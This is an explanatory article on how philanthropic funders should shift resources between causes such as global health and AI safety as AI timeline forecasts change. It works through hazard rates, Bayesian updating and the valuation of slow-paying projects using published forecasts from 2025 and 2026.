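# Reallocating resources across causes as timeline estimates change

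## What is being reallocated, and what a timeline estimate says

Foundations and other charitable funders divide limited money and labour among problems such as malaria, factory farming, engineered pandemics, and the risk that advanced AI escapes human control. How much good each kind of work does depends partly on what the world is like when the work takes effect. For some large funders, the biggest unknown about that future world is when AI will become capable enough to change civilisation. A forecast of that date is called an AI timeline, and these forecasts have changed a great deal. When a timeline changes, a funder who took the old one seriously has to decide whether to reallocate money and labour, how much, and how soon.

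### Causes and the next dollar

A cause area is a broad problem, such as global health, that competes with others for the same resources. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas), the philosopher William MacAskill lists the movement's usual causes as global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work on the movement itself. He would add eleven more, from the welfare of AI systems to the governance of space, so a change of forecast can alter which causes are on the list as well as how much each one gets.

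Marginal value is the good done by the next unit of money or labour put into a cause. It may be far below the average for everything spent there so far. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger gives the working rule that an extra dollar should do roughly as much good in any of the organisation's funds, and that where it does not, money should move to the funds with higher returns until it does. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year.

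Diminishing returns eventually stop the flow of resources into a cause, because a funder takes the best opportunities first and each additional dollar then does less good. In 2026 Coefficient Giving halved the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, because it expected to have more money and so to fund less cost-effective opportunities. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or must buy healthy life at $100 per year of life, compared with $50 under the old bar. GiveWell (2026), which recommends charities to donors, lowered its own threshold the same year. Searching for new opportunities can slow the decline in marginal value. When Coefficient Giving had earlier lowered its bar to 2,000x, it credited newer areas such as lead exposure with keeping the drop small.

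Payoff lag is the time between funding a project and seeing its benefits. In 2019 Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety. When the project ran its first cohort under its later name, MATS, it had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 scholars, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. A funder who expected transformative AI by 2022 would have had little reason to make that grant.

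### A timeline as a distribution

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation. The philosopher Toby Ord offers some rough markers in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen events that people mean when they talk about timelines, from AI reaching a given capability in a laboratory to the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Most forecasters choose something narrower than transformative AI, but they don't all choose the same thing, so two people who both name 2030 may be forecasting different events.

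A single year is also a poor summary of what a careful forecaster believes. Ord's main example is the distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, held in early 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, was 2030. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

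The three figures differ so widely because the distribution has a long right tail. AI cannot arrive earlier than now, but it could arrive very late. A policymaker who is told "2030" will probably take that to mean 2029 to 2031. Ord thinks an honest paraphrase is closer to "it could be next year, or it could be six presidential terms away, and there is a one in five chance that even this range is wrong".

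For planning, two other quantities are more useful than the median, and both follow from the same curve. Write *F*(*t*) for the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year *t*. The chance of "not yet by year *t*" is then

*S*(*t*) = 1 − *F*(*t*).

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. To get it, divide the probability that falls within the year by the probability still left when the year begins:

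*h*(*t*) = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − 1)] / *S*(*t* − 1).

Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. The rest of the table below is calculated from those numbers, and the last row assumes that 10% of the probability falls after 2051.

| Period | Arrives in the period | Not yet by its end | Arrives, given not yet at its start | Average hazard per year |
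|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 72% | 28% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 37% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| January 2037 to about 2051 | 14% | 10% | 58% | 6% |

In the second row, 35 of the 72 percentage points still left in January 2029 fall in the following four years, which is 49% of them. A constant yearly hazard of 1 − (37/72)^(1/4), or about 15%, would shrink 72% to 37% in four years.

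So the yearly chance of better-than-human AI arriving first rises, then falls. MacAskill expects the fall because part of today's progress comes from unusually fast growth in investment, which cannot continue once AI takes up as much of the economy as it feasibly can. If better-than-human AI has not arrived within ten years or so, the yearly chance should drop a lot.

The table also implies that the median moves later as years pass without such AI. Suppose January 2029 comes with no such AI and no other news. Half of the remaining 72% is 36%, and the curve falls to 36% just after January 2033. The median has moved from 2030 to 2033, and the forecaster has changed their mind only about the years that have passed.

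*S*(*t*) matters to a funder because projects take time to produce results. If a project takes *L* years to do so, and transformative AI would wipe out its value, then the project keeps a share *S*(*L*) of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord applies this to a book that needs about five years from plan to influence. Ord's distribution (median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years) is later and broader than Kokotajlo's. It gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 curve, it would keep about half. The book is still worth writing on either estimate if the next best use of the author's time is less than half as good as the book would be at full value.

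Kokotajlo has since moved. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast of which Kokotajlo is a co-author, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At the other end stand the expert panellists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), who answered in April and May. Their milestone was a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and, if so, a median year of 2050. That "if so" matters. Multiplying through gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional median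 lands somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since medians across people do not multiply exactly.)

### Two decisions, and who makes them

A revised timeline can affect both how a funder splits its budget between causes and how fast it spends. Coefficient Giving's lower bar for global health grants shows why these should be kept separate, though people often conflate them. Its main reason for lowering the bar was the prospect of more funding, which it admits may not materialise. A secondary reason was that AI might transform the world within years, which made it and its largest funding partner, Good Ventures, more willing to spend now. A belief about AI therefore helped speed up spending on health. Meanwhile, Berger warned that the organisation's AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, even though its leaders were paying more attention to short timelines, because some staff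 would spend the year building organisations able to absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

Foundations face both decisions directly. Advisory organisations such as GiveWell, or the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, face them indirectly, since a change in their recommendations redirects other people's money or working lives. Small donors have easier decisions than foundations, because a few thousand dollars will not use up the best opportunities in any cause. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* accordingly allows that smaller donors may sensibly stay within one area, while a funder of Coefficient Giving's size spreads its money across several moral and empirical outlooks. Careers are harder to reallocate than money, because one person cannot easily split their time between epidemiology and machine-learning research, and a doctorate or a major career change takes years to become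 useful.

Some resources are easier to move between causes than others. Uncommitted money is the easiest, since next year's budget can go to a different cause with little effort beyond making the decision. Staff take longer to redirect because much of their expertise is specific to a cause. Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard in 2015, a couple of years out of law school, to lead its work on farm animal welfare, and Berger describes how the team's results compounded over the following decade. Little of what Bollard learned about corporate supply chains would transfer to AI safety. Berger also treats grantmakers' time as a separate scarce resource, because starting a new organisation initially takes far more labour per dollar than expanding an existing one. This is why Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 for developing staff in many causes at once, which gave it option value, the added value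 of keeping later choices open.

Reputation can hardly be reallocated. Ord worries that if AI develops slowly, many years without the promised upheaval will discredit the ideas of people who warned of it. A funder that has told the public to expect transformative AI by a certain year can redirect its grants when the year passes, but it can't as easily change people's memory of the prediction.

### An imaginary funder

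In a simple model of the trade-offs, a funder has 100 million a year, in any currency, to divide between AI-risk work and global health. Each cause has a value weight, which is the good that a unit of spending does there when both causes have received the same amount.

| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| AI-risk work | 6 | 2 |
| Global health | 4 | 4 |

The funder initially assigns short timelines a probability, or credence, of 25%. The expected weight of AI-risk work is therefore 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 2 = 3, compared with 4 for global health. For any credence *p*, the weight is 2 + 4*p*, so each extra percentage point adds 0.04 and the two causes are equal at 50%. If returns never diminished, the funder would put everything into global health at 49% and everything into AI risk at 51%. Real causes do have diminishing returns, so the funder also has to decide how much to shift.

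The weights are assumptions, and the flat 4 for global health is the least realistic. The forum post *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* gives the example of deworming, which aims partly to raise incomes over several years and so looks less attractive if AI is about to make economies grow very fast.

A 25% credence in "short timelines" is also meaningless without a cut-off date. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gives roughly a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who used their own milestone, don't reach about 25% until the early 2040s. A funder could adopt either forecast and truthfully report the same credence in "short timelines", so it should fix the milestone and the date before it starts updating.

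### Why the question became pressing

AGI forecasts moved decades earlier within a few years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the mean estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, fell from 50 years away to five in four years. The definition of AGI behind that estimate is flawed, but other groups' forecasts moved in the same direction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then drifted later, to 2030.

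Staff, programmes and expectations do not change that fast. Bio Anchors, the forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra built at Open Philanthropy in 2020, had a median of 2053. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that even a 2023 revision to 2043 now feels late. Berger, who spent most of the past decade on the global health side, admits that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow, and that he was a worse forecaster than the people with short timelines. Coefficient Giving did not make it a goal to be able to respond quickly if timelines proved short until early 2025. Claire Zabel, who leads that work, was still building the team in March 2026.

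## How timeline forecasts change and how much weight a revision deserves

The imaginary funder gives short timelines a credence of 25%. Sooner or later somebody will publish a benchmark result or a new forecast that bears on that number, and the funder will have to decide how far to move it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

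new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if timelines are short, divided by the probability of seeing it if they are long. A 25% credence in short timelines is odds of 1 to 3. A signal three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones raises the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%, and the funder's two causes then have equal weight. A second such signal raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

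The funder should weigh a signal only by its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the signal is under short timelines than under long ones. Even an astonishing new AI model should not change the funder's credence if it was equally likely under both. If the second signal only repeats the first, its ratio is also 1, and the credence stays at 50%.

### Years in which nothing arrives

A year without transformative AI is evidence too, though weak. Suppose the hazard rate is 20% a year if timelines are short and 3% if they are long, and the funder starts from even credence. Three uneventful years have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 in the short case and 0.97³ = 0.913 in the long one, so the credence in short timelines becomes

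0.512 / (0.512 + 0.913) ≈ 36%.

Each quiet year multiplies the odds of short timelines by 0.8/0.97, or about 0.82. It takes nearly six quiet years to offset one signal that triples the odds, and after ten the funder would still give short timelines a 13% probability.

When the possible hazard is lower, each occasion without the event provides even less evidence about whether the hazard exists. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new weapon Ukraine receives carries a 2% chance that Putin launches a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three new weapons arrive without a launch should still assign the first theory a probability of 48.5%.

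A year without major advances is stronger evidence against short timelines when those timelines also imply visible steps along the way. Ryan Greenblatt had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 fairly plausible. When it didn't happen, Greenblatt lowered the estimated probability of fully automated AI research before 2028, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The evidence was more mixed for 2033, because the year's results had strengthened the case for extrapolating a steady trend in time horizons (the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability), and that trend leads to automation fairly soon. Greenblatt still judged the evidence for lowering the 2033 estimate to be stronger.

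A long enough wait can also change forecasters' theory of how AI progresses. In the interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord argues that if more computing power has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the field may need new concepts whose timing nobody can predict. Forecasters would then need to lower the hazard rate under "long", a change that a calculation with fixed hazards leaves out.

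### Changes of mind that a forecaster can see coming

Suppose the funder knows that a report is due next year, and thinks the chance of a striking result is 60% if timelines are short and 20% if they are long. Its credence in short timelines is 25%, so the overall chance of a striking result is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. A striking result would raise that credence to 50%, and any other result would lower it to about 14%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 25%, the same as the funder's starting credence. The average would match the starting credence with other numbers too. If the funder expected its credence to average 35% after the report, it would already have reason to be at 35%.

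Under the rule, the funder's credence in "short" can be likely to fall even though its expected change is zero. With the hazards of 20% and 3% and even credence, there is an 88.5% chance of a quiet year, in which transformative AI does not arrive and the credence falls to 45%. In the remaining 11.5% of cases, transformative AI arrives and the credence rises to 87%. The funder can therefore predict that its credence will probably fall a little, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the likely fall. The median date always moves later in quiet years, so a run of later medians is not a sign of bias.

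The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to a common reaction to new frontier models such as GPT-4 in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Many people who weren't worried about AI risk try the new model and become much more worried. Their reaction makes sense if they didn't expect AI to improve so soon. If they did expect it, they learned little from the release and should have been more worried beforehand.

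A funder whose credence is 25% can consistently expect at most a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 75%. With any higher chance, its average future credence would exceed 25% even if it fell to zero in every other case. A funder that thinks it will probably be at 75% in two years should therefore raise its credence today. Carlsmith is less prescriptive about private gut feelings, which are harder to correct than budgets. In the discussion under the essay, Carlsmith takes being in this position as a sign that something is off, but sees no obvious belief that people in it should force on themselves.

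Forecasters sometimes publish estimates that they already expect to revise in a particular direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that private information pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected the next update, one to three months away, to go in that direction. He kept the model's median anyway, so a funder who copied it was copying a number that Kokotajlo already expected to revise. Mowshowitz raised a similar problem about the rush to shorter timelines in November 2026, complaining that people were correcting an earlier failure to update and should have made many of these changes months before.

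*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) gives an example of the better response. It charts other people's revisions and shows that everyone in the chart who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Its author took this as a reason to move earlier at once.

### How much movement is too much

A forecaster who keeps swinging between optimism and pessimism without becoming surer of anything looks unreliable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) provides a way to test this. It defines the movement from a credence *p* to a credence *q* as (*q* − *p*)², and the uncertainty in *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. For a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

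The proof is short. In one step, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The forecaster already knows *p*, and *p* − *q* averages zero because a Bayesian expects no drift. The whole expression therefore averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins and the claim that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. Each result is equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

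Now suppose the funder's credence goes from 25% to 50%, back to 25%, and up to 50% again. Each step adds 0.25² = 0.0625, for a total movement of 0.1875. That equals all the movement the funder should have expected between its starting point and final certainty, yet its uncertainty has risen from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The equality holds only on average over all the paths the funder might have taken, so a path that looks like overreaction, as this one does, may not be. If each signal is right three times out of four, a perfect Bayesian follows exactly this path about 7% of the time. Proving overreaction would take far more movement. Movement is never negative, so a Bayesian has at most a 5% chance of moving at least twenty times the expected amount. From a start at 25%, that is a total movement of 3.75, or sixty swings of 25 percentage points. For a start at 50%, the same calculation gives 5, but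 Augenblick and Rabin have tighter cut-offs. They prove a cut-off of 2.07 and suspect from simulations that the true one is near 1.31, which would still take about twenty-one such swings.

Many series of forecasts together show more about whether revisions are justified than a single series does. Across more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found that forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. Forecasters who revised a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Augenblick and Rabin also found that price movement on the betting exchange Betfair nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once they removed very short-lived price changes.

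Whether people overreact or underreact to new evidence may depend on how strong it is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Most AI news is a weak signal, so a funder should suspect that it adjusts too much to ordinary news and too little to decisive evidence.

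Forecasts also change because of noise. In the forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster corrected their numbers after thinking harder and admitted, "My views aren't that stable on reflection."

The test does not work on forecasts stated as dates. Probabilities run from zero to one, so a large swing is easy to recognise, but dates have no such bounds. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be highly likely under some process. A list of medians that goes 2027, 2030, 2028 therefore doesn't show that a forecaster revised badly. This is another reason for the funder to fix its milestone and date in advance, so that it can check its own record later.

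### The dated record

Published revisions rarely keep the same milestone. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared its old and new models on the "superhuman coder", an AI that would give a company the equivalent of many fast copies of its best programmer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead forecast the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues centred on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI good enough that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a far broader milestone.

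| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over four years | Metaculus | AGI, by that site's definition | 50 years away | 5 years away | Evidence, perhaps also who was forecasting |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project, Lifland's parameters | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly the model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | New data, benchmark version and threshold |
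| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | New data and benchmark version |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | All mainly non-physical occupations | – | 2050, if before 2100 | – |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | All mainly non-physical occupations | – | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | New methods, clarified condition |
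| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | New methods, clarified condition |
| 10 November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown | Evidence, mainly one report |

The estimates are medians or the output of a model run with median settings, except for the Metaculus figure, which is a mean, and the November row. Lifland and colleagues' other forecasters also thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027.

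Individuals' successive forecasts show the same zigzag. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, most forecasters moved earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved later. The chart mixes several definitions of AGI and rounds the dates of the forecasts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the moves than for their size.

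### New evidence, new models and new definitions

The December 2025 revision was the AI Futures Project's largest in that table, and very little of it came from observing AI progress. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to giving partly automated AI research a smaller effect on progress. The old model had overlooked diminishing returns to software research and also contained a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. The last year came from new parameter estimates, but only 0.6 of that year reflected time horizons growing more slowly than the old settings had predicted.

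A corrected model is still a good reason to change a forecast, since the old number was wrong. But the correction is new information about the forecast rather than about AI, and the next one could move the date in either direction. A funder should discount such numbers to allow for errors that nobody has found yet. Lifland did this in December, giving a personal median of mid-2032 when the model gave late 2030, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data.

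The causes of the April revision were more mixed. New models had stayed on the fast trend, and the forecasters shortened their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. They had also switched to a new version of the benchmark. Kokotajlo separately cut the time horizon required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That last change reflects faster progress, but it also lowers the threshold for what counts as an Automated Coder.

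According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters decided in August to assume that AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. They had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen among the common mistakes about timelines, and a funder needs a forecast of what will happen. A funder that thinks governments may intervene would need to move these dates later before using them.

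Some revisions have causes that are hard to classify. In the history kept by AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI fell from 2060 to about 2050 in 2022, after AI beat expectations on two benchmarks. The move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 has a weaker basis. Lifland no longer remembers the full reason, but thinks it was partly from spending time with people whose timelines were shorter. In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, misreported a revision by comparing the single most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over nine months.

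A funder with a fixed milestone can give no weight to the part of a revision that comes from a change in the forecast's definition. It can restate the new forecast in terms of its own milestone and then check whether any of the revision remains.

### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

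| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
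| AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. It did, but many of Todd's forecasts had landed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the scale of the tests, overlooking that on a steady curve, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

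The misses therefore share a cause, and a funder shouldn't count them as five independent failures. They do justify moving a slow forecaster's near-term dates somewhat earlier. It is less clear how far they discredit the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, because that milestone concerns the wider economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The panel's expectations have also risen. On a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, the average among experts who answered twice rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

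Kokotajlo and Lifland erred in the other direction, though by less. In February 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. With more data, they raised that to about 75% in July and to 70–90% in August. The scenario showed the course they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so a pace below 100% was unsurprising. This record gives a funder more reason to trust them than a typical superforecaster on the next two years of AI capabilities. No one could yet have a track record on transformative AI itself.

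### One report and many revisions

Most of the November 2026 revisions stem from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

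A result that surprising means the model was probably wrong somewhere, but a low probability under one model is not a likelihood ratio. The funder still has to estimate how likely such a report would be if timelines were long, which depends partly on how reliable the measurement is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

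The imaginary funder can include that doubt in its calculation. Suppose a sound report would show a doubling with a probability of 60% under short timelines and 20% under long ones, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance the measurement is mostly noise, in which case a doubling would appear 40% of the time under either timeline. The probabilities then become 50% and 30%, and the ratio falls to 1.67. The funder's credence in short timelines rises from 25% to 36% instead of 50%.

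Doubts about what METR's report measured are also a reason to revise timelines less. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly, although Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main explanation for faster progress, but it did not rule out growth in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its trend, that alone could speed up progress 1.24-fold. Tadepalli also distrusts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. If AI really made researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was about 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of only 1.3x.

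Tadepalli points out that METR's report bears on whether AI can automate AI research. People with long timelines often accept that it might, but doubt that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that excels at everything else, because other fields need data that takes time to collect. The report doesn't address that doubt. A funder who uses "short timelines" to mean that transformative AI is near should therefore respond less to the report than one who means that automated AI research is near.

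The funder risks counting the report several times. Cotra (2026) drew on the same public report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra is a colleague of the METR team, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft. Lifland and colleagues published their forecast four days later and name the METR report as its biggest single influence. If the funder treated the two posts as separate signals that each tripled the odds, it would go from 25% to 75%, when one piece of evidence justifies 50% at most. The analyses do add some information, such as the range of dates that different methods give. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the same evidence puts the Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028.

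### Whether another year of data will narrow the forecast

A reader of the December 2025 model asked whether data from 2026 should reduce the uncertainty about full coding automation. The AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily increase. The forecasters would probably be slightly more confident if timelines came to look shorter or stayed the same, but they might be less confident if timelines came to look longer.

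The asymmetry comes from the forecast's long right tail. In August 2026 Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The first two dates are less than three years apart, while the last two are about forty years apart. News that rules out near dates therefore moves probability to later dates, where it is spread over decades. The AI Futures Project also expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so each remaining step of progress takes longer and its date is harder to predict.

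Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for better-than-human AI shows how the range of likely dates can widen as time passes without its arrival. The 80% interval ran from 2027 to about 2051, or 24 years. If such AI has not arrived by January 2029, the 28% of probability before that date drops out. Assuming the late hazard of 6% a year continues past 2051, the new 80% interval runs from late 2029 to about 2056, or 27 years. A funder that had delayed a decision until the range narrowed would have three more years of evidence but a wider range.

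## How a shorter or longer timeline changes the value of work in each cause

A funder that can't wait for forecasts to narrow has to estimate how a change in them affects the value of each project it might fund. The effect depends mostly on how long the project takes to produce benefits and how much of those benefits would remain once transformative AI arrives. Both factors vary as much within a cause as between causes. For example, the same revision can make a slow AI-safety project worthless but hardly change the value of a fast malaria project.

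### The payoff-lag formula

Let *b*(*t*) be the good that a project does in year *t* if transformative AI has not arrived by then, and *a*(*t*) the good it does in that year if it has. *S*(*t*) is again the chance of "not yet by year *t*". The project's expected value is the sum, over all years, of

*S*(*t*) × *b*(*t*) + [1 − *S*(*t*)] × *a*(*t*).

In the harshest case, nothing survives arrival, so *a*(*t*) is zero. With a constant yearly hazard *h*, *S*(*t*) is (1 − *h*)^*t*. Suppose a new forecast raises *h* from 5% to 25%.

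| | Value kept at 5% | Value kept at 25% | Loss from the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that pays off in year 2 | 90% | 56% | 38% |
| Project that pays off in year 10 | 60% | 6% | 91% |

The slow project suffers so much more because the higher hazard applies again in each of the ten years.

A shorter timeline reduces the ten-year project's value much less if half of its benefit would outlast the arrival of transformative AI. The project then keeps 80% of its full value at the low hazard and 53% at the high one. This 34% loss is slightly less than the two-year project loses when nothing survives. If AI would instead double the benefit, the ten-year project gains 39% from the shorter timeline. So a funder can't tell from a project's slowness alone whether a shorter timeline would lower its value.

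*S*(*t*) should also refer to the event that would end the benefit, which may come well after the milestone in a published forecast. For example, a malaria programme stays useful after a laboratory builds an AI that can do all white-collar work. Its benefit ends when something better reaches the villages where people catch malaria, or when no one is alive to catch it.

### Ord's book under the newer forecasts

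Toby Ord's five-year book would deliver all its benefit on a single date, and none of that benefit would outlast the arrival of AGI. On Ord's own timeline, the book keeps about 80% of its value. In the essay for Forethought, Ord recalls doubting whether to start *The Precipice*, an earlier book on existential risk, because AGI might have been too close. There was enough time, but that is weak evidence that there will be enough for the next book.

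The forecasts of late 2026 imply much larger losses. On the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a book begun that month loses 35 to 65% of its value in its first fourteen months. If the hazard over the remaining wait of nearly four years is 15% a year, the highest in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the book keeps 19 to 35% of its original value. The 15% is an assumption, and someone who shares the November view would probably choose a higher number. Cotra points out that if the current acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, in which case the book would keep none of its value.

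Three months earlier, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project had estimated a 60% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. Interpolating between those dates gives about a one in three chance that coding is still not fully automated after five years. Full coding automation should come before transformative AI, so on that forecast the book keeps at least a third of its value.

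| Forecast | Share of the book's value kept | How much better it must be than a quick alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | About 50% | 2 times |
| Halstead, August 2026 | At least 32% | At most 3.1 times |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026, then 15% a year | 19–35% | 2.9 to 5.3 times |

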